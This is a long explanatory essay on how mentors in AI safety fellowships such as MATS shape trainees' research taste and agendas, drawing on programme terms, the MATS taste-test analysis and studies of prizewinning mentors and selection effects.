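# How mentors shape research taste and the choice of research agendas in AI safety

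## Mentors, research agendas and AI safety fellowships

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of aims its developers never intended. Interpretability researchers look inside AI models to find out why they behave as they do. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can carry out a cyberattack unaided. Oversight researchers study how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Researchers in the closely related field of AI control look for safeguards that hold even when a model is trying to get around them. Theorists work on the underlying mathematics and philosophy, such as when trust in an AI system would be justified. Governance researchers study laws, company policies and international agreements.

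Many people enter AI safety through a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which a newcomer carries out a project under an established researcher, called the mentor. Doctoral supervisors fill the same role in universities. Anyone learning research under a mentor is a trainee, and a trainee in a fellowship is a fellow. Besides technique, trainees can learn research taste, which is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. That ability may be getting more valuable. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, told senior applicants to a 2026 residency that framing an agenda and choosing the right work matter more and more as AI models improve. Anthropic was recruiting people with those skills, so the claim is partly a sales pitch, but it is consistent with the fact that AI already writes much of the field's code.

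### Topic, agenda and method

A mentor can pass on a topic, an agenda or a method without passing on the other two. For example, if a fellow wants to know whether a language model is deceiving its users, the topic is deception, but that determines almost nothing about how to study it.

A research agenda is a linked set of questions, methods and assumptions that guides a series of projects. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised about 60 fellows at a programme called MATS, has an agenda that includes deception among many other topics. According to MATS, Nanda asks how current research falls short of where it should be when artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) arrives, then selects the problems on which researchers can make progress using today's models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025),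 an entry in a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with trying to reverse-engineer a network completely. A reasonable person could reject at least two of the agenda's assumptions: that findings on current models will apply to later ones, and that partial understanding is enough to make a system safer.

A method is narrower than an agenda. To detect deception, a fellow might train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts, for example, whether the model is stating something false. The fellow might instead read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both methods fit within Nanda's agenda.

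Other mentors would approach the same topic very differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wants a systematic and theoretically grounded way to explain how networks produce their behaviour, and it looks for fellows with strong mathematics. A fellow there could care just as much about deception and spend the summer on a proof. A trainee can also change topics but keep much of the mentor's agenda. For example, someone who leaves Nanda's group to study AI welfare might still choose problems by whether today's models allow progress on them. Comparing only the titles of the trainee's and mentor's papers would miss that influence.

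### From application to paper

MATS is an educational research nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that publishes detailed terms for every stage of its fellowship. Its summer 2026 cohort, its largest until then, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors by MATS's own figures. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and ran for 12 that summer.

Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance, and then streams within them. A stream is one mentor or mentor team with its own agenda and fellows. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison fits because mentors rank the applicants they want, and fellows generally arrive with a mentor and an agenda already settled.

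The project remains open, and streams differ greatly in how it is chosen. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let the fellows decide on tactics. One mentor in AI control proposes several projects by default but will listen to other ideas. In a stream on agent foundations, a branch of theory, mentor and fellow discuss the mentor's current research and the fellow's interests, and try to settle on a topic by the second week. The "megastream" is a coalition of mentors who share one application. It opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the AI control group Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, state their preferences, and from the second week work under whoever pitched the project they get. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas, but these face strong competition from the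 researchers' pitches.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the project lists of four programmes and compared the projects to bets. The comparison is a good one because each project shows what an established researcher thinks is worth several months of a fellow's time.

Fellows work 40 hours a week. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between; at ARC, two or three hours is not unusual. At the minimum, a fellow gets about 12 hours of scheduled time with their mentor over the summer. That is little time to pass on research taste, which is hard to put into words. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a member of the MATS staff who helps with plans and stalled projects. Fellows share offices, meals and housing with people from other streams. Some of what later looks like a mentor's influence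 will have come from research managers and other fellows.

MATS (2026) sets two milestones for the 12 weeks. The first, in past cohorts, was a project proposal or research plan. The second is a poster that fellows present at a symposium attended by people from across the field. A finished paper often takes longer, so fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. About 75% of fellows continue into the extension. In the megastream, those who continue usually become first or joint first author of a paper.

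The extension matters for any argument about how much a mentor can do in so short a time. MATS estimates that it accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. For roughly three fellows in four, the "three-month fellowship" lasts nine to fifteen months, although MATS expects them to work with much more autonomy during the extension. The endorsement rule also gives fellows who hope to stay on a reason to choose work that their mentor thinks well of.

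For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute (running and training models), and covered housing, meals and travel. These terms change quickly. MATS moved to three fellowships a year with the autumn cohort, which ran for 10 weeks at $5,000 a month. For winter 2027, it is offering $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for compute in technical streams.

### How this differs from a doctorate

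A doctorate usually takes three to six years, depending on the country. The money comes from a university, a supervisor's grant or an outside funder. In a neighbouring field, for example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives its highest-ranked students up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). A student who lives on a supervisor's grant has to do roughly what the grant promised. MATS pays its fellows itself, so their funding restricts their choice of research less. Fellowships at AI companies restrict it more, because the mentor's employer both pays the fellow and decides which questions have priority.

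Fellows and doctoral students probably differ less in their initial freedom to choose a topic than one might expect, since many doctoral students also begin with a problem from their supervisor. But a thesis has to be the student's own contribution, and over several years a student has time to fail at one project, drift for a while and find another. A fellow with 12 weeks has to settle on a project in the first two or three, and a bad choice uses up most of the fellowship.

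Doctoral students typically have one main supervisor, sometimes with a second supervisor or a committee that occasionally sees the work. A fellow has one mentor or a small team for a few months, and may well have a different one the next year. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety training programmes, describe a common path for researchers that starts with an introductory BlueDot course and continues through the ARENA programme, the part-time SPAR fellowship and MATS to a junior research job. Someone who follows this path has worked under at least two mentors before their first job. Each mentor has had less time to shape the trainee than a doctoral supervisor would, but has also worked with them earlier, when they had fewer settled views. It isn't obvious whether the shorter time or the earlier start matters more.

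MATS recently added the MATS Residency, which is closer in length to a doctorate than its fellowship is. The residency lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One of its tracks is a two-year staff post for researchers who want to build an independent agenda without doing a PhD or a postdoc. The residency is meant for people who already have a substantial body of work, so it does not replace the fellowship as a way into the field.

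### Other programmes and the size of the field

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects in line with the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with its mentor. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, when Anthropic started the programme as a pilot for 10 to 15. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for compute.

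OpenAI is running a pilot of its Safety Fellowship from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI gives them credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

Astra is a five-month, in-person fellowship at Constellation's research centre in Berkeley, with one stream for empirical research and one for strategy and governance. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a stipend of $8,400 a month, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists the current round as running from September 2026 to February 2027. Three of the listed mentors, from OpenAI and Anthropic, take part through their own companies' fellowships, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research mentors for both Astra and MATS. Because of this overlap, the number of programmes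 overstates the number of separate sources of ideas.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. Trainees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and in spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects. It typically looks for mentors with research experience on the level of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. A person can therefore be a fellow one year and a mentor the next, passing on judgements they formed only a year earlier.

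The PIBBSS Fellowship takes about 20 researchers at a time, mainly doctoral students and postdocs in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Each fellow has a dedicated mentor for a project that connects their field to AI safety. The current round runs for about three months in Cape Town, and PIBBSS pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation. The parent organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence, held the summer 2026 round in London. Fellows have usually already had an academic supervisor in another subject, so the AI safety mentor builds on research taste that the supervisor helped to form.

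Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation, which runs Astra, estimate the total at 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, across about 20 programmes. The estimate comes from a post in which they announced a residency for people in non-research roles and argued that the field's training leans too heavily towards research. A high estimate supports that argument, and they give no breakdown. Anyone who did both SPAR and MATS within the year may also be counted twice. The estimate is still plausible because the part-time programmes are large. Kairos counted 309 trainees on 80 projects in SPAR's autumn 2025 round, or nearly four per project. At that rate, the spring 2026 round alone would have taken in about 500. A good share of the fellows are therefore doing research alongside a job or a degree and meeting their mentors by video call, so what is true of MATS fellows spending a summer in Berkeley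 may not be true of them.

### What a mentor might change

The most visible thing a mentor might change is the trainee's research topic. A fellow who spent a summer training probes to detect deception may still be studying deception five years later, or may have moved to a very different topic. Published papers make this fairly easy to check.

A mentor might also change a trainee's willingness to take on projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. This is harder to observe, because failed projects seldom become papers. It is also hard to separate from the effect of the fellowship's format, because a fellow who needs a poster in 12 weeks and an endorsement soon after has reasons to choose a safer project, whatever the mentor's attitude to risk.

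Later impact is how much the trainee's work ends up mattering to other researchers or to the safety of actual systems. Citations are the usual proxy, but they are a poor fit for a field where some of the most useful work is a safeguard inside a company or a clause in a law. A mentor's contribution is also easiest to overrate when judged by impact, because well-known mentors can choose among strong applicants, some of whom would have done just as well under somebody else.

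## What research taste is and how it is learned

A trainee's research taste is harder to see than their topics, because taste shows in which projects they pursue and which they reject, and a publication list leaves out nearly all the projects they rejected.

A researcher can misjudge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, before the results are in, in several ways. They may have strong preferences, such as for elegant proofs, that don't help them choose better projects than they would at random. They may recognise a good project only once the paper is out. Or they may correctly see that five ideas are all promising but not know which to do first, a decision that a fellow with 12 weeks has to make.

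AI researchers define research taste more or less broadly. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah adds the ability to pick good ways of attacking them. Neel Nanda's definition in *My research process* (2025) is much broader and covers every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd results to follow up and what to put in the write-up. The definition used here is close to Olah's fuller one. The choice of definition matters because a trainee can get good at designing clean experiments within months and still be poor at choosing an agenda.

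### Skill, knowledge and values

Olah separates taste from technique using the example of a chemist, who must be skilled with vials and pipettes whatever the experiment is for. In machine learning, technique includes training models and writing good code. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, written in 2017 for an earlier OpenAI fellowship, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2020) considers choosing the right problems even more important than raw technical skill. His impression as an experienced researcher, which he doesn't support with data, is that very able and hard-working people who fail to do great research mostly fail because they work on unimportant problems.

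Taste also depends on knowledge of the topic. Olah warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing hands-on work. But knowledge mostly covers what other people have already tried, and two people with the same knowledge can bet on different approaches. Schulman gives an example from graduate school, chosen with the outcome already known. DeepMind had shown that the Q-learning method could learn to play Atari games, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided that it didn't suit teaching a simulated robot to run. Schulman stayed with a different family of methods, which led to TRPO and PPO, the algorithms Schulman is now best known for.

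Values are the hardest of the three to separate from taste. Suppose two researchers agree that a project has a one-in-five chance of producing a reliable test for whether an AI model can suffer, but disagree about how much such a test would matter. They make the same forecast, so the project's outcome wouldn't settle their disagreement. Taste covers forecasts of how likely the project is to give a clear answer, what that answer would change, and what it would take to get it. Whether the project is worth pursuing also depends on the researcher's aims, so it only makes sense to judge someone's taste relative to an aim.

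A mentor who turns down an idea in a weekly meeting may not explain whether it looked unlikely to work or just didn't interest them. The fellow may then remember it as a bad idea even if the mentor only had other priorities.

### Two trainees

Two hypothetical fellows, Ines and Karl, spend the same summer with the same mentor, training probes to detect deception. Ines stays with the topic and publishes three more papers on it. Given five possible projects, she prefers the one most like her mentor's last paper, and she can't say what result would make her drop the project.

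Karl moves to governance and studies how AI companies report safety incidents. Before starting a project, he writes down which finding would change what a regulator does. He looks for the dullest explanation of any pattern, and he abandons most of his ideas within a week. His old mentor knows little about incident reporting but would recognise Karl's way of choosing projects.

By the definition above, Karl has learned some of the mentor's judgement while Ines has learned a topic and a technique, even though the titles of her papers look more like the mentor's. Karl's judgement may still not amount to good taste in governance. Nanda cautions that taste often translates poorly between fields and can bring counterproductive habits with it. For example, a mentor's insistence on quick experimental tests could lead Karl to neglect legal questions that can't be tested that way. Only the results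 of his choices can show whether the standards he learned work in governance.

### Learning at someone's side

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic argument that a trainee has to learn this kind of judgement from a person. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he held that scientists rely on a great deal of knowledge that they can use but can't fully put into words, which he later called tacit knowledge. A textbook can't teach rules that nobody can write down, but an apprentice can learn them by watching and imitating a master, who follows some of them without knowing it. Polanyi accepted the awkward consequence that the apprentice has to trust the master's way of working before being able to judge whether it is any good.

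In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Written descriptions were available, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

This is good evidence for tacit knowledge, because a laser either works or it doesn't. But the laboratories lacked technique. They had already decided that the laser was worth building, and Collins's case does not show whether people can learn from papers how to make that sort of decision.

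Hans Krebs, a biochemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1953, described something close to taste in a 1967 essay on the making of scientists. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* includes his answer to what people learn from distinguished teachers: "Above all, what they teach is high standards." Krebs reasoned that people judge themselves by comparison, so a scientist who has never worked near an outstanding one can easily overrate their own work. Harnack House's *Hans Krebs* recounts that he had been an assistant to Otto Warburg, another laureate. High standards can apply to choosing an experiment or just to carrying it out carefully, and only the choice is a matter of taste.

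Laureates like to trace such lineages. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biochemist Christian de Duve describes a chart in the Giessen laboratory of the chemist Justus von Liebig that traces a long line of prizewinners back to Liebig. He adds that Hugo Theorell, a pupil of Warburg, had three laureates among his pupils, and that Carl Cori had six. These lineages start from the winners and work backwards, so they leave out the pupils who did not win a prize.

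The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman was more systematic in *Scientific Elite* (1977). She followed the careers of all the American Nobel laureates up to 1972 and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of the 92 laureates who did their prizewinning work in the country, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. Ernest Rutherford alone taught 11 future prizewinners. The laureates told Zuckerman that subject knowledge was the least of what they had gained. It mattered more to them to see how their mentors thought and to learn what counted as an important problem and a good enough answer.

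Zuckerman's interviews bear most directly on taste, because the laureates distinguished it from subject knowledge. But they are recollections, often recorded decades after the events, and everyone interviewed had succeeded. The interviews could not include scientists who learned the same lessons from equally demanding teachers and then had ordinary careers. The figure of 48 out of 92 would also be high even if laureates taught their students nothing, as long as they got the best students.

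More recent work on prizewinning mentors also appeals to tacit knowledge. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Brian Uzzi, a professor of management, suggests that students pick up how their mentors come up with questions and brainstorm. Uzzi and two colleagues inferred this from career records, which showed that the students who did best had moved to subjects different from their mentors'. Something besides subject knowledge therefore seemed to be helping them. Uzzi also believes that tacit knowledge passes most fully in person. If so, remote programmes such as SPAR are at a disadvantage, but this is hard to check because papers and academic family trees don't record how often students and mentors met in person.

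### Ratings in place of results

Nanda thinks research taste is hard to learn because data is scarce, not because taste is mystical or innate. A researcher may wait months to find out whether a project was a good choice. Olah gives the same explanation and estimates that a person gets only a few pieces of real feedback on their taste each year.

Olah and Nanda both suggest using a mentor's opinion as a substitute. In one of Olah's exercises, the trainee lists research ideas and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. After some reflection, the two discuss any ideas they still disagree about. Nanda advises trainees to predict a mentor's answer, and the reasoning behind it, before asking a question. When the prediction is wrong, the trainee should find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't, then paraphrase the mentor's argument until the mentor agrees they have it right.

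Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the network has to act and then wait for a reward. Doing research alone is like slow reinforcement learning, and a mentor provides the answers early. A fellow who brings ten ideas to each weekly meeting will have the mentor's ratings of 120 ideas by the end of a 12-week programme, but will have seen the outcome of perhaps one project.

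This fits Polanyi's view. A mentor can rate an idea 3 out of 10 without being able to explain why, and a trainee who sees enough ratings may learn to predict them. So ratings can convey tacit knowledge, at least in principle, although the discussion afterwards probably teaches more per idea.

Schulman emphasizes a researcher's surroundings more than exercises. He recommends reading papers critically and reflecting alone, but also joining a group that works on similar topics and asking experienced researchers what to work on. He sees no shame in taking someone else's idea, since the skill lies in choosing which idea to take and executing it well. As evidence that surroundings matter, he notes that bursts of important work tend to come from a few groups, which he attributes to their high density of expertise. This is fairly weak evidence about taste, because such groups also attract strong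 applicants, money and computing power.

Ratings record what the mentor thinks of an idea, so the trainee learns to predict the mentor. This improves the trainee's taste only to the extent that the mentor is right. A fellow who feels at the end of a programme that their taste has improved may just agree with their mentor more often.

Some researchers think listening to mentors does more harm than good. When Olah asked for suggestions online, Christian Szegedy replied that most of his research errors came from heeding the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that others had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to offer advice. Olah also expected many PhD students to find it very hard to set their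 own agenda from the start. That seems right, and it suggests relying on a mentor's ratings more at first and less later. Olah's list includes an exercise for the later stage, in which researchers ask where their community's taste has been wrong in the last few years.

### Why taste is hard to check in AI safety

A researcher who designs a bad experiment may find out within days. They can tell whether a project was a good idea within months, by seeing whether the results hold up and interest people. It can take years to find out whether an agenda makes advanced AI less dangerous, and for some agendas there may never be an answer. The systems an agenda is meant to protect against may not exist yet. If they arrive and nothing goes wrong, it will be hard to tell whether the research helped or the danger was smaller than researchers thought.

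Nanda expects taste in choosing research problems to develop more slowly than taste in designing experiments for this reason. A fellowship is long enough for many rounds of feedback on experiments, at most one on a project, and none on an agenda. A mentor with ten years in the field has had perhaps two or three rounds of feedback on agendas, all hard to interpret.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in detail how neural networks compute their outputs, shows how slow this can be. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. By then, Nanda had concluded that its most ambitious goal, to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking, was probably out of reach. Nanda is one of the field's founders and has mentored many of its researchers, so some of them chose their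 work partly on a judgement he has since revised.

A project's failure doesn't show that choosing it was poor judgement. A project with a one-in-five chance of a hugely important result can be a good choice, even though it will probably fail. Telling poor taste from bad luck would require seeing many such choices by the same person, but a researcher can make only a few when each project takes five years.

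Nanda's team has responded by focusing on problems where today's models allow progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a move to proxy tasks, which are empirically testable stand-ins for a later safety problem. A trainee can then find out fairly quickly whether a technique works on the proxy task. Whether success on the task is good evidence about the later problem is still a matter of judgement, and the trainee will usually have to rely on the mentor's.

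### The MATS taste test

MATS tried to measure taste directly when it selected fellows for summer 2026. It reported the results in *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned and undated analysis online by May 2026. About 2,200 people applied. MATS used language models to score applications against rubrics and combined the scores into a composite. In the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the composite, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The streams then ranked only the applicants with high enough composites.

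Many of the empirical streams also asked applicants to take a taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction called the "nanobot scenario". In all, 393 people took the test, and streams ranked 103 of them.

The analyst used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores predicted whether an applicant was ranked. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. The taste test had an AUC of 0.634, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.570 to 0.694. The composite did about equally well on the same people, at 0.624.

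MATS also sorted the test-takers into grades:

| Grade on the taste test | Applicants | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated (misused AI tools) | 24 | 12% |

The correlation between the taste score and the composite was only 0.03. The taste score still predicts ranking, which random noise would not, so the test seems to pick up something that the composite misses. If the two scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, using both should raise the AUC to about 0.68, so the analyst may have understated the test's value in concluding that it adds nothing dramatic.

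These numbers have several limitations. MATS had already used the composite to screen out most low scorers before this stage, which probably makes the composite look like a weaker predictor than it is and may also shrink the correlation. Test-takers had higher composites than applicants who didn't take the test, so the results may not apply to the whole pool. The analyst also kept the cheaters in the sample, which lowered the test's AUC because they scored high but were rarely ranked.

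A more serious problem is that mentors could apparently see the scores. The analyst says that streams "looked past the score" of applicants who had cheated. If mentors knew the scores when they ranked everyone else, they may have ranked some applicants highly because of the test, which would then predict the rankings partly because it had influenced them.

Even without that problem, the outcome being predicted is mentors' approval, so a high AUC would mean that the test identifies the people mentors want, for whatever reason. It wouldn't show that those people go on to choose better projects, and the analysis appeared before that summer's fellows could have finished any projects.

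Asking mentors again at the end of the programme might not help much. After earlier cohorts, mentors rated their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on taste. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings in each of four cohorts. Mentors who think well of a fellow tend to rate that fellow highly on everything, so a fifth rating for taste would probably move with the other four.

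### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents are doing a growing share of the research work that follows the choice of a question. OpenAI published its latest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the rise.

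Faster execution makes some parts of research taste more valuable and others less. Suppose a fellow has ten ideas for experiments, and each would take a month by hand. They can try three at most in a summer, so a lot depends on picking the right three. If AI agents cut each experiment to a day, the fellow can run all ten, and skill at ranking them matters much less. The outcome then depends on whether the list contained a good idea and whether the fellow can tell a real result from an agent's error.

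But all ten experiments could succeed without showing whether the agenda behind them will make any AI system safer. Agents can't do much to help researchers find that out sooner, and they let a researcher do more work on the wrong agenda in the meantime. So as experiments become easier to run, taste probably becomes less valuable where feedback is quick and more valuable where it is slow. Easier experiments should also help trainees develop taste where feedback is quick, since someone who finishes several small projects in a summer sees several of their own choices turn out well or badly.

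All this assumes that people will keep choosing research agendas. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. But that fraction is a poor guide to the agents' influence on research priorities, because an agent could choose an entire agenda in one paragraph, while code takes up far more text.

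OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more informative. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

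Scientists in other fields already ask AI what to work on. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring broad directions. When they were developing a specific question, they typically brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. A trainee can therefore do Olah's exercise without a mentor and get a hundred ideas rated in a minute. If the ideas are for short experiments, the trainee can soon check the ratings against results. For AI safety agendas, the trainee has no more results for checking a model's ratings than for checking a mentor's.

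## Whether good mentors make successful researchers or attract them

Because research taste is hard to observe, one way to test whether good mentors pass on good judgement is to compare their trainees' careers with those of other people's trainees. On average, their trainees do better. But well-known mentors can choose the most promising applicants, so some or all of that advantage may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who ended up with which mentor rather than from what the mentor did.

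### A mentor who teaches nothing

Selection alone can produce a large gap between the success rates of different mentors' trainees. Suppose mentors make no difference, and strong candidates succeed 40% of the time while other candidates succeed 10% of the time. If half of a star mentor's trainees are strong, compared with a fifth of an ordinary mentor's, then 25% of the star mentor's trainees will succeed and 16% of the ordinary mentor's will.

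Of 100 people who train under the star, 20 of the 50 strong ones and 5 of the other 50 succeed, a success rate of 25%. Of 100 who train under the ordinary mentor, 8 of the 20 strong ones and 8 of the other 80 succeed, a rate of 16%. The star's trainees succeed more than one and a half times as often only because more of them were strong to begin with.

The ratio grows when success is rare. Suppose success now means winning a major prize, which strong candidates do 2% of the time and others 0.1%. With the same mix of trainees, the star's trainees win 1.05% of the time and the ordinary mentor's 0.48%, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio can't go above 2.5, because strong candidates are 2.5 times as common among the star's trainees as among the ordinary mentor's.

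Comparing strong trainees only with each other would remove the selection effect, but a researcher studying careers usually has little more than publication lists and university names to judge who was strong. When choosing trainees, the mentor has read the application, and may have interviewed the applicant or know their former teacher. Trainees also choose mentors, and the most ambitious may seek out the most demanding ones.

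A mentor can attract stronger trainees and also teach them well. If the star also raised every trainee's chance of success by 5 percentage points, the star's trainees would succeed 30% of the time. An observer would see a 14-point gap but couldn't tell from the success rates alone that 9 points came from selection and 5 from teaching.

Randomly assigning trainees to mentors would show whether good mentors make successful researchers or attract them, but no large study of scientific careers has done this. Researchers have instead compared mentors with similar records, or looked for events that changed a trainee's mentor for reasons unrelated to the trainee.

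### Mentors with matching records

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) is the best-known comparison of similar mentors. It is also the source of Uzzi's view that students pick up tacit knowledge from prizewinners. The paper covers nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017, and uses thesis records and academic family trees to identify who supervised whom.

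Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who were alike on 11 attributes, including field, gender, university rank, topics, publications, citations and number of students. Attributes that change over a career had to match in each year from the mentors' first publications until one of them won a scientific prize. Mentors with equal records should attract equally able trainees. But the future prizewinner already had an unusual ability to do and present celebrated research, and trainees could learn from it before the prize was awarded.

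To keep the mentor's later fame from affecting the comparison, the main analysis includes prizewinners' trainees only if they graduated before their mentor won the prize. These trainees were 5.2 times as likely as matched mentors' trainees to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios were similar when the sample included only those who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize.

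Those raw ratios fall to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the academy in a regression that compares trainees within the matched groups and adjusts for other differences. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes and 1.0 to 2.0 for the academy, so the effect on academy membership could be close to nothing.

Besides adjusting for selection, the regression holds constant the trainee's own citation impact and number of co-authors. To the extent that a good mentor raised these, the adjusted ratios understate the mentor's effect. Of two trainees with equally cited work, the one whose mentor went on to win a prize had about twice the odds of winning one. That trainee's work may have been better in ways that citations miss, or the mentor may have advocated for them. Advocacy seems plausible for the academy, whose members elect the new members. In the same regression,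 a mentor's own membership (odds ratio 2.1) predicts a trainee's election better than the mentor's future prize does.

Ma and colleagues checked in several ways whether the two groups of trainees were equally able to begin with. Both groups took first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and IQ scores for a sample of them did not differ significantly. Unexpectedly, the future prizewinners' trainees had weaker publication records for about ten years after graduation, with 28 citations a year against 37 for the other trainees, before overtaking them.

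People who had learned to choose harder and more important problems would probably start slowly and succeed later. But the slow start is also evidence that the two groups differed early on, and nobody can be sure that the mentor caused the difference. Some trainees may have overtaken the other group around the time their mentor won the prize, which could have drawn attention to their work.

The database did not record the future prizewinners' unusual ability, but prospective trainees could have seen signs of it by reading the mentor's papers, hearing the talks and asking people in the laboratory. A mentor who is good at choosing research problems may also be good at choosing applicants. If half of the future prizewinners' trainees were strong, and a fifth of the matched mentors' trainees were, selection alone would give a ratio of about 2.2 for a rare prize, as in the example above. That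 is enough to explain the adjusted ratio of 2.1, but not the raw ratio of 5.2. For selection alone to produce the raw ratio, strong candidates would have to be more than five times as common among the future prizewinners' trainees as among the matched mentors'.

Selection may also partly explain why the trainees who moved to other topics did best, since people with good ideas of their own are more likely both to leave the mentor's topic and to succeed. The most successful trainees also wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) links patterns of continued collaboration to later success in computer science. Selection may contribute to that link too, because a researcher whose independent projects are failing has a good reason to keep writing with a former mentor. Whatever the shape of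 the relationship between topic divergence and impact, it can't by itself show that leaving the topic caused the success.

Closer matching on measured traits doesn't solve the problem, because matched pairs can still differ in anything the records leave out. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026) formed about 62,000 matched pairs from bioscience records, and the largest remaining imbalance in a measured trait was 0.015 standard deviations. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) treats differences that mentors' measured performance can't explain as a hint that less visible kinds of mentoring matter, but unmeasured differences between the students would produce the same pattern.

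Selection could also explain a result from biomedicine. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers and concluded that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than doctoral mentors. But postdoctoral mentors can more easily choose people who will succeed, because they can read applicants' papers, while most doctoral applicants have few or none.

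Later accounts tend to leave out these cautions. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article on the legacy of the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, presents the prizewinner results under a heading about "scientific proof" of mentorship's influence on careers.

### German mathematics after 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors within two years. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors made up 18% of mathematics professors but accounted for 47% of citation-weighted publications.

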